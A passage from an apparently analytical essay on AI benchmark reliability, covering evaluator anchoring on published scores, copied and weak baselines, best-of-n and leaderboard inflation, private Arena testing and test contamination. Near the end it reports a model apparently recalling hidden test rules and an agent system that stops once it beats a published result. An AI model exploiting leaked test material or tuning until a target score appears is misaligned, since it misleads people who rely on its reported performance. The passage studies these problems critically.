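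The matching method also raises doubts. The same model often has different names in different databases, so Donahue used a language model to match them. The study's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward reasoning variants of models and arbitrary thresholds for removing outliers. If a developer's score at a high-effort setting were matched with an outsider's score at the default setting, the developer would appear to have exaggerated. The direction of the difference is believable because Epoch AI's smaller and more careful comparison tends in the same direction, but 5 points is probably a poor estimate of the difference on any particular benchmark.

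Published scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified can differ widely. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% with Epoch AI's scaffold and 76.3% according to OpenAI. This 8.3-point gap is far too large to be chance, since repeated runs of a coding agent on this benchmark can have a standard deviation of only about one point. GPT-5.2 scored 74% in Epoch AI's run, closer to OpenAI's figure for that model. The post attributes the differences to the scaffold, but Epoch AI had also removed problems whose tests gave unstable results, so the two organizations may have used different sets of problems.

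### Different models, tasks and services

A second evaluator often measures something slightly different. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, Epoch AI's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was lower than the one OpenAI had announced months earlier. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives several possible reasons. The released model was a different version, tuned for chat and everyday products. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, all the released versions used less computing power than the early version it had tested. The benchmark had also grown from 180 problems to 290.

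With so many changes, the two scores in effect measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that either was wrong. It is also weak evidence about anchoring, because Epoch AI had no reason to expect the scores to match.

A problem with the service that runs the model is harder to classify. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers and found empty replies, rate-limit errors that counted as wrong answers, and one provider that ran a model at the same reasoning effort whatever the evaluator requested. Providers were noticeably worse at serving a newer model than an established one. An outside evaluator who tests a model in its first week may therefore correctly measure a badly served version of it.

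Faults like these mostly lower scores, and providers fix them over the following weeks. Outside scores would then start low and rise toward the developer's number, even if no evaluator had read it. Gradual anchoring on the published value would produce the same trend, so a test for anchoring would have to use evaluators who ran the model at the same time through the same service.

Developers sometimes change their own published numbers too. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its Astra model. The reported hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copy and 2% in a copy from about three hours later. The previous model's rate fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same revision. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance.

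A correction like this could show whether later re-measurements follow the published number, but hardly anyone could have finished an independent test in three hours. A correction after several weeks, with outside results from before and after it, would be much more informative.

### Whether the gaps count against anchoring

The eight-point gap on SWE-bench Verified rules out a stopping rule with a tolerance of a point or so, at least for Epoch AI's run of GPT-5.1. Weaker anchoring is still possible, since the gap might have been even larger without it. However, switching scaffolds can change GPT-5's score by up to 11 points, so an eight-point gap between two organizations using different scaffolds is roughly what one would expect without any anchoring.

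For GPQA-Diamond, the expected gap between a developer's score and Epoch AI's is small. Changing the extraction rule moves the score by about a point. Suppose that a model's score also varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer ran the benchmark once and Epoch AI averaged 16 runs, the two scores would typically differ by about 1.6 points. The average absolute difference in Epoch AI's eight comparisons was 1.4 points, so the agreement isn't suspiciously close. If the developers averaged many runs as well, the expected difference would be only about 0.6 points, and the actual scores would be further apart than expected by chance.

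Epoch AI says it uses the same documented settings across models in its own evaluations, which leaves little room to adjust the setup for each one. It has somewhat more room with open models, because it has to find a reliable provider. If that search led to anchoring, Epoch AI's scores should be closer to the published ones for open models than for closed ones. In the GPQA-Diamond comparison, the average difference was 1.5 points for the four models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large) and 1.2 points for the four closed models. This gives no hint of anchoring, but four models in each group are too few to detect a modest effect, and Epoch AI may have used the developers' own services for some of the open ones.

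The best argument against strong anchoring is that evaluators' scores for the same model agree closely on GPQA-Diamond, where their choices of method matter little, but differ widely on SWE-bench Verified. On agent benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold and the reporting rule can each move a score by ten points or more. Evaluators with that many defensible choices should find it easier to reach a known score, so strong anchoring would keep the gaps small. The observed pattern is what we would expect if evaluators ran their own procedures and reported the results.

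There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, agent benchmarks are expensive, so evaluators may have wanted to match the developer's score but run out of money. Regrading is cheap, but most benchmarks have a standard grader, and replacing it would be hard to justify. Second, an evaluator of an agent can easily explain a mismatch. Anderson and Hüttel would have had no good explanation for a speed of light that differed from everyone else's, so a discrepant result would have looked like a mistake. Someone who gets 68% where OpenAI got 76% can blame the scaffold and publish. They can then stop looking for errors because the explanation is plausible, whether or not it's right. This protects the second score from the influence of the first, but real errors may go unnoticed.

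### Which comparisons become public

Published comparisons probably exaggerate how often scores disagree. Masters and colleagues were looking for discrepancies, and nobody catalogues harnesses that produce matching scores. Users also have more reason to write about a score they can't reproduce than about one they can. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, sampled 662 discussions about models on Hugging Face. Only 12 were about benchmark performance, and the concerns they found included difficulty reproducing reported results.

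The choice of denominator can have an even larger effect. Reuel and colleagues found divergence in just over half of their 181 groups of scores, which suggests that disagreement is normal. But of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% exceeded the same 5% threshold. The lower figure may understate disagreement, since many of those pairs may have had no comparable scores.

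Some of the divergences may also come from matching the wrong records. For example, Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 came in several sizes, so the 41-point gap may well come from comparing a small model with a large one. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in matching benchmark names could inflate the number of disagreements. They also apply the same threshold to every benchmark, whatever its sampling error. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, two properly conducted runs of the same model would often differ by more than 5 points.

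Selection can also work in the opposite direction. An outside evaluator who gets a strangely low score may suspect the provider, postpone publication and never return to it. Epoch AI normally makes sure that a run has no remaining errors before reporting its score, which is sensible but leaves room for selective error-checking. Publishing the number of abandoned runs and the reasons for abandoning them would show how often mismatches go unreported in this way, but evaluators rarely do so.

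## Papers that copy or rerun earlier scores

Researchers who present a new model usually compare it with older ones. They can run the older models again or copy the scores from earlier papers, which requires no new runs. Copying can make papers agree without anyone testing whether a new run would give the same score. Abandoned runs can also hide disagreement between scores.

Suppose a developer reports 80%, four later papers copy that figure into their tables, and one outside evaluator runs the model and gets 74%. A reader who averages all six numbers gets 79%, but only two of them are measurements, and those average 77%. The reader may also dismiss the 74% as a mistake, because five sources seem to contradict it. Copying has made the published scores cluster as anchoring would, although nobody adjusted a result toward an earlier value.

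Identical scores can reveal copying. Two separate runs of the coding agent that averaged 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified would solve exactly the same number of the 500 problems only about one time in twenty. If five papers all report the same score to one decimal place, four of the scores were almost certainly copied.

### Machine translation from 2010 to 2020

The most thorough count of copied scores covers machine translation research. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences that had "MT" or "translation" in the title and compared the quality of at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded by hand the automatic measures used, any human evaluation of the translations, any statistical significance testing, and any scores copied from earlier work to support a conclusion.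 They counted a score as copied only when they found evidence of copying, so the true number may be higher.

Copying was rare before 2015. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the papers did it.

Almost all the papers used a measure called BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a machine's translation shares with a human one. BLEU scores depend on how the evaluator prepares the text. Marie and colleagues scored one system's Chinese-to-English translations after several common kinds of preparation. The translations got 36.6 points unchanged, 38.2 in lower case, and 39.5 after the researchers standardized the punctuation and split the text into smaller units. In most papers, according to Marie and colleagues, a lead of 1.1 points would count as good evidence of a better system. A researcher could therefore copy a rival's 36.6, prepare the text differently, and report a large improvement with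 the same translations.

SacreBLEU, a tool introduced in 2018, standardizes text preparation and prints a record of the settings. Its use was still far from the norm in 2020, even in papers that copied scores.

The systems often differed in their training data too. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of the papers claimed that one method was better than another even though the systems had used different data. Marie and colleagues looked for this problem only in papers that copied scores, so nearly every paper that copied must have had it. Small differences in the data can change scores a lot. When Marie and colleagues lowered the length limit for training sentences from 120 word pieces to 60, their English-to-German system's score dropped from 30.9 to 26.6.

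Copying a score also rules out the usual significance tests, because they require the older system's translations and the earlier paper gives only the score. Papers that copy the score therefore repeat any error in it.

### Copying in reports on language models

The closest recent counterpart is *The novelty exposed*, the survey of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Twenty-two of the reports copied scores from elsewhere. Of those, 18 copied only some of their scores, so a single table could contain numbers from several procedures. For another 11 reports, it was unclear whether any scores were copied. Copying doesn't seem to be increasing as it did in machine translation. Nine of the 14 reports from before 2024 copied scores, compared with 13 of the 26 since then.

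These counts are less reliable than the translation survey's. Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled the cases where they differed. The first two gave the same answer about copying for 82% of the reports. A script confirmed that every quotation existed, but no human has checked the coding.

Even a score from the same harness can go out of date. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes a version number that the maintainers raise whenever a change to a benchmark's code could affect scores. It advises users to rerun the older model on the current version. This can be expensive for agent benchmarks, as the document acknowledges, and the expense is a large part of why people copy earlier scores.

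### Baselines that came out too low

Rerunning a baseline avoids the problems of copying but can introduce new mistakes. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that usually rewards a model for correct answers. The papers claimed that it improved the reasoning of language models, in some cases even with random rewards. Most of them gave the model a score before training that was well below the one reported by its developer, Qwen, or found in standardized tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Several models scored lower after training than other evaluators had found they scored before training.

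*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, tested the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, gives the disputed baseline as 49.4%, against 64.3% elsewhere. The choice of baseline changes the apparent benefit of training considerably:

| What the training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
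|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Answers matching wrong labels | 74.0% | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Random answers | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| The right format | 65.8% | 16.4 | 1.5 |

The last column probably understates the gains, because it compares scores from two different setups. If the better setup adds 15 points before training, it may well add some afterwards too. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't run any of the models, so their comparison is enough to cast doubt on the claimed gains but not to measure the real ones.

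*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) nevertheless says they tried and failed to reproduce the seven papers' claims. Anyone who relied on that description would count a set of measurements that nobody made.

The low baselines are the opposite of what anchoring predicts. A researcher following Birge's stopping rule with 64.3% in mind would have looked for a fault after seeing 49.4%, because the 15-point gap is more than six times the usual standard error for 500 questions. The researchers published the low score anyway, and they had less reason to question it because a low baseline makes the training look better.

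It is less certain how clearly they knew of a higher value. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives this model 55.4%, but on the full MATH benchmark and with worked examples in the prompt, so someone who had checked only that report could have found 49.4% believable. Two other papers on reinforcement learning, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, reported 64.8% and 63.6% on MATH-500, so a comparable figure was available.

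There may also be no single correct baseline for this model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the disputed paper, found that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the model's performance by 19.4%. This placeholder prompt worked better than Qwen's default prompt and the one Hochlehnert and colleagues had used. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* accepts part of the criticism by warning that Qwen models can show large gains that don't reflect any real improvement in ability.

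Weak baselines also occur outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites McGreivy and Hakim's study of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated how well the standard methods performed.

### Checking a harness against a published score

People who build harnesses, by contrast, benefit when their scores match published ones. Checking a new harness against a published score is therefore the closest thing in AI evaluation to the stopping rule.

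The rules for contributors vary. In lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task*, the guide to adding a benchmark to EleutherAI's harness, contributors learn to validate the settings file, inspect a few prompts and try a run on 100 questions. The guide doesn't ask them to match a published score. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* is stricter. The maintainers may turn down a benchmark if there are no published results for a leading model to check it against. (They no longer accept code for new benchmarks, but they keep a register of implementations that other people maintain.)

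*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that the collection's maintainers at the time required results within 5% of the reference implementation and investigated anything further away. Such investigations were fairly common, often because the original researchers hadn't published settings such as the temperature. To save money, contributors often ran only 10 to 20% of the questions, or as many as they could run for $100.

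A fifth of a 500-question benchmark is only 100 questions, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is 4 points. If the tolerance means 5 percentage points, a correct implementation would fail about one time in five, and its author would look for a fault that didn't exist. An implementation with a fault that lowered scores by 5 points would pass about half the time. So the rule can't pull results very close to the published value, but it also often misses moderate errors.

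Reproducing a reference implementation can also copy its mistakes. Abbas and colleagues list buggy reference implementations among the obstacles they met, and warn that a widely used collection could spread an error to many researchers. They also had people read the logs to check whether a capable model or a human could complete the tasks, which can reveal a broken tool even when the score looks right.

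*RSI Arena* (2026) checked its harness on six benchmarks with published scores for one model. The largest difference was 2.7 points, on a benchmark with 100 questions, where chance could easily produce a gap of that size. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compared 18 of its scores with the original ones and found a median difference of about two points, but two coding scores differed by about 13 points. Dream-7B, for example, had a published HumanEval score of 57.9% and scored 44.5% in the paper's test.

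The researchers blamed differences in how the original scripts generated or processed the answers, and kept their own settings the same for every model. Using the same settings protects well against anchoring, but it also left two rival models with unusually low scores. Running the original scripts to confirm the explanation would have made the results more convincing.

### Settings changed until the numbers matched

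Some papers aimed only to reproduce an earlier number. In *In harmony with gpt-oss*, Mavrin (2026) tried to reproduce OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. OpenAI had disclosed neither its harness nor the tools it gave the model. A larger version of the model scored 26% on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, far below the 62.4% OpenAI reported.

The logs contained a strong clue. The larger model had tried to use a file-editing tool called apply_patch 860 times, although nobody had given it one. Mavrin suspected that it had learned to use the tool in training. He ran the smaller model without any tool definitions, recorded which tools it tried to use, and supplied the ones that turned up repeatedly. He also wrote a harness that used the model's own message format instead of converting its messages to a more common one. The new scores were extremely close to OpenAI's:

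| Benchmark | OpenAI | Mavrin |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 with tools | 90.4% | 91.7% |

This case is the best defence of matching a published score. The missing tools were a real fault, comparison with a known score helped expose it, and anyone using the model with a standard harness would have badly underestimated it. The 860 calls to a missing tool were also evidence of a fault regardless of what score OpenAI had reported.

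The last few tenths of a point are harder to explain. If each SWE-bench score came from a single run, and those runs varied as much as the 63.5% agent's did, two gaps this small would occur together only about 2% of the time. The close match may have been luck, but Mavrin calls reproducing the published results "the real test of our approach" and gives no scores from earlier versions of the harness. At the high setting, he also let the agent try again whenever it ran out of room for its text, which could only raise the score. A reader can't tell whether he would have made the same choices if the score had already been 62%.

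*Pixtral 12B* (2024), a report on a Mistral AI model that reads images as well as text, describes a more deliberate search. Mistral found that commonly used prompts gave leading models far lower scores than their developers had published. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, GPT-4o got 58.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39.6%, mainly because the prompts didn't specify how to write the answer. Mistral chose prompts that reproduced the published results of these two models, which raised their scores to 85.1% and 87.6%, and then used the same prompts for every model.

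Several open models did much worse with these prompts than their developers had reported. In an appendix, the team adjusted the prompt and the marking rule for each model in turn to see whether it could recover the reported score. The ChartQA results were:

| Model | Common prompt | After adjustment | Reported by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 41.2% | 83.4% | 83.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 67.2% | 80.2% | 80.0% |
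| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.6% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 14.8% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 33.8% | 91.7% | 85.5% |
| Molmo 72B | 75.6% | 82.3% | 87.3% |
| Molmo-D 7B | 27.0% | 76.7% | 84.1% |

The first two rows look like results of the stopping rule, since their adjusted scores are less than half a point from the target. The other rows don't fit that pattern. Llama 3.2 90B ended up 6 points above its target, and Molmo-D 7B ended up 7 points below. Across all the benchmarks in the appendix, only 14 of the 34 adjusted scores were within two points of the reported ones. Even people who were openly trying to match a reported score often couldn't, or stopped before they matched it.

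### When matching becomes circular

Using a known result to set up an instrument is normal. A shopkeeper can adjust a scale until a one-kilogram weight reads one kilogram, and then weigh apples. But the shopkeeper can't then use the scale to confirm that the weight was accurate. Similarly, Mistral's prompts may be a fair way to test Pixtral, but GPT-4o's scores with those prompts add little support to OpenAI's figures, because Mistral's team had selected the prompts to reproduce those figures.

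Changing an evaluation to match an earlier score is also circular if the match is the only reason for the change. The Llama scores in Mistral's appendix depended on the most lenient marking rule, which counts a reply as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. Mistral warned that this rule can accept wrong answers, used it only for illustration, and labelled the results clearly, so they weren't misleading. An evaluator who adopted the same rule without saying so, because it gave the expected score, would have replaced one error with another.

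The risk grows with the number of things an evaluator can try. Suppose reasonable prompts give a model an average score of 76%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the developer has published 80%. About one prompt in nine would give a score within a point of the published one. An evaluator who tried ten independent prompts would have roughly a 70% chance of finding at least one such prompt, and could easily believe the developer had used it.

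One protection against anchoring is to match the method before looking at the earlier score. *Reproducing Dataset Evaluation Results from Large Language Model (LLM) Papers (Technical Reports)*, AISBench's guide for users of another harness, tells them to align their settings with the procedure in the original report. This works only if the report describes the procedure, and developers may disclose little of it, as with gpt-oss.

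An evaluator can tune the harness on one model and then test whether it also reproduces scores not used in the tuning. Fixing a real fault should improve those scores too, but finding a lucky prompt probably won't. Mistral's results allow a rough version of this test. The team reported that its common prompts also worked for smaller closed models, except for Claude 3 Haiku's score on ChartQA. But its table also shows Haiku scoring 74.6% on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, where its developer had reported 88.8%.

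## Pressure to report higher scores

Mavrin and Mistral's team were trying to match scores that other people had published. A developer with a new model wants instead to beat the best score so far. Physicists who measure a constant gain nothing from getting a higher value. Their colleagues reward accuracy and seldom question a result that agrees with the accepted one. In AI, a score that only equals the previous best gets little attention, however accurate it is.

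The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) assumes in its theory of leaderboards that researchers care only whether their model beat the previous best. Published papers suggest that this is roughly right. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) found that the share of papers claiming state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews a family of methods for training on data in which one category is rare. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported their own as the best overall, and the remaining study was the only one that registered its plan in advance. Each of the 68 methods may have been the best when it appeared, but a method that ranks first in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it.

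*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found a similar imbalance in research on equation solvers. Of 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat a standard method, often a weak version of it, and four reported doing worse.

Anchoring pulls later measurements up or down toward an earlier value, whereas pressure to report higher scores mainly raises a developer's first score. If that score is too high and outside evaluators keep looking for faults in their own tests until their results match it, those results will seem to confirm the inflated score.

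### The best of several runs

A developer can inflate a score without cheating on any single run. Suppose ten variants of a model are equally good, each with a long-run score of 80%, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. One run has only about a 7% chance of reaching 81.5%. But the chance that all ten stay below 81.5% is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so the best of the ten is as likely as not to get there. On average, the best of n runs exceeds the long-run score by

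n × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

standard deviations, where φ and Φ are again the height of the bell curve and the area to its left. For ten runs this is 1.54, so the developer should expect to publish a score about 1.5 points too high.

| Runs | Expected excess of the best (points) | Standard deviation of the best (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
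| 50 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The coding agent that averaged 63.5% over ten identical runs behaved much like this. Its best run scored 65.0%, 1.5 points above its average.

The best of several runs varies less than a single run does, as the last column of the table shows. If two companies each published the best of ten runs of the same open model, their scores would typically differ by about 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 for single runs. Both scores would be too high, and their unusually close agreement could look like anchoring even if neither company had seen the other's result.

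In practice, variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the variants' long-run scores also had a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten would score about 2.2 points above the average variant. About half of that lead would be real and the rest luck.

Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026), in *EASYCLASSIFIER*, measured how much of the best score in a comparison comes from luck. They split each of ten public datasets, on subjects from breast cancer to voting, in half at random three times. They compared seven standard classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) on the first half, picked the one with the highest score, and tested it on the second half to see how good it really was.

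The winner's own score was 2.5 points too high on average. It was 2.9 points too high under what they call common practice, which also lets information from the test cases leak into data preparation. A separate final score, obtained by repeating the whole comparison while holding back cases for a last test, was 0.7 points too high. So reporting the winner's own score added about 1.8 points to the overestimate.

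A single small dataset, on low birth weight, contributed over a third of the 2.5-point average. The winner scored 63.8% on that dataset and 55.0% on its untouched half. Without that dataset, the average falls to about 1.8 points. Hassanat and Altarawneh also tried a dataset with random labels, on which no classifier can really do better than 50%. The winner scored 55.6% when it was picked and 48.8% on the separate final test. These are small classifiers rather than language models, but picking the highest scorer inflates its score in the same way.

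Leaderboards also pick winners, from among different developers' models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this inflates the top score by drawing many random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking all the models on each. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, two models tied for first at 79.2%, and they estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

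Because this luck comes from the choice of tasks, an outside evaluator who reran the leaders on the same 500 tasks wouldn't see the score fall by 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also note that the top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. This comparison is a little harsh, because the scores the new leaders overtook were probably inflated too.

People with no stake in a model can also raise its reported score. The dataset behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) keeps the highest score when a model has several from different settings. This is reasonable because a low score may come from a poor setup, but it also favors scores that were high by chance.

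### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 17 points above another is expected to win about 52% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

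To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the paper's figures conflict. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in the summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the detailed account.

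LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than chance would explain. In its own simulation, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes raised a rating by only about 11 points, and the effect shrank as new votes came in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the disputed simulation mixes up luck in a rating with real differences between variants. LMArena argues that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

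The operators are right about the 17-point gap. If Singh and colleagues' ranges of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, the scores of two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose between two chance results will choose the higher one. With errors that large, the higher of two identical copies' scores would be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be just over 20.

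The operators' estimate of 11 points is compatible with these figures, because the operators assume more votes and therefore a smaller error of around 5 points per rating. So private testing could noticeably inflate a rating based on few votes, but luck alone is unlikely to produce gains of 50 or 100 points.

New votes correct the error only gradually if the lucky early votes still count. After 3,000 early votes and 2,000 new ones, an 11-point error would shrink to about 7. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the leaderboard's policy as of April 2026, still lets companies test several variants and see the results privately. It marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every private result and a limit of, for example, three variants at a time. The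 highest score among three equally good variants is about 0.8 standard errors too high on average, compared with 2.0 among 27.

A company can also publish an accurate score for a model that customers can't use. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Every score in such a table could be correct even if no single model would achieve them all. Even a careful outside evaluator would get lower scores from the released model.

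Private testing also gives companies more user questions to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the same training would raise an Arena rating.

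### Test questions in the training data

Training on questions that resemble a benchmark's can raise the score more than it raises general ability. Training on the benchmark's own questions and answers is worse, because the model can recall the answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident, since developers collect training text from websites that may include copies of the test.

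*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for leaked test questions in four public base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test. The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, apart from differences in spacing and capitalization.

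ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. In one case it even copied a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and none. The study then calculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks again, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
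|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The leak is hard to dispute, but the new ranking is less convincing, because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%. Only 14.6% of the questions hadn't leaked, so ERNIE answered about 97% of those correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got about 92% of the leaked questions right and 86% of the others.

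Either the leak helped much less than the adjusted scores suggest, or ERNIE had also memorised many questions that the strict test missed. The published scores aren't enough to tell which is true, but scores on new questions of the same difficulty could be.

Later stages of training can also expose a model to test material. In the same study, researchers tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. According to an AI judge, the model mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. The researchers also tested models on 89 programming tasks and altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder.

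Removing exact copies of a benchmark from the training data can leave paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions behind, as Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*. To test for this, they had models rewrite 100 questions with information missing and irrelevant material added. Several damaged versions together sometimes led to better answers than one faithful copy, which they interpret as a sign that the pieces helped the models recall the original. But several versions may also help because one can contain a detail that another lost. Still, they are right to warn that two models with the same score may not deserve the same confidence.

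Contamination can make scores agree closely on a misleading value even if no evaluator is anchored. Suppose a model would solve each of 500 tasks 60% of the time without having seen the answers, but it has memorised the answers to 300 of them. It always solves those 300 and solves 60% of the rest, so its expected score is 84%. Every evaluator who runs the benchmark properly will get a score near 84%, including one who has never seen another result.

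The scores will also agree more closely, because only the other 200 tasks now vary between runs. The run-to-run standard deviation falls from √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points, to √(200 × 0.24)/500, or 1.4 points. The memorised answers shift every score in the same direction, as Millikan's wrong value for the viscosity of air shifted all his measurements of the electron's charge.

Hiding the published score from evaluators would remove anchoring but leave contamination unchanged. New tasks would remove contamination if they were equally difficult and absent from the training data, but evaluators could still anchor on the published score. An evaluator who suspected both problems would need to make both changes, preferably one at a time.

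### The previous best as a target

The previous best score could act as a different kind of anchor. It gives researchers a natural place to stop, even though it belongs to another model and so isn't direct evidence of what theirs should score. They have a reason to keep adjusting a model that is just behind, and they can publish once it moves ahead. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes researchers who keep modifying a method until they reach a publishable result and then devise an explanation. It calls the chase for records "SotA-hacking" (SotA means state of the art).

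When a developer reruns a benchmark until the model beats the previous best, the scores that beat it by the least tend to be the most inflated. Suppose the previous best is 80% and the new model's long-run score is 79%, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point. Each run has a 16% chance of beating 80%, so the developer will need about six runs on average. The first score above 80% will average 80.5%, which is 1.5 points too high. If the model's long-run score were 81%, it would usually beat 80% on the first run, and the published score would average only 0.3 points too high.

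At least one automated system reportedly uses a rule of this kind. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that reads a paper, gets its code running, and tries to beat the main published result. According to *ScientistTwo* (2026), which describes a different research system, AutoSOTA stops as soon as it beats that result, in one case after a single round of changes. AutoSOTA beat the original methods in 105 papers by an average of nearly 10%. That average doesn't suggest narrow wins, but it could combine many small gains with a few large ones, and a single change to a method may overshoot the target by a lot.

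No published study appears to have tested whether benchmark results bunch just above the previous best. The closest test comes from medicine. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers. For a model that predicts disease, the AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk estimate than one without it. Researchers often call a model good or excellent if its AUC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

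If nobody were aiming for these thresholds, a graph of all the values should be smooth, but White and colleagues found too many values just above each threshold and too few just below. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, so selection by journals probably isn't the whole explanation. This is strong evidence that researchers aim for a known number. But the AUC thresholds are fixed, shared round numbers, whereas the previous best differs between benchmarks and changes every time somebody beats it.

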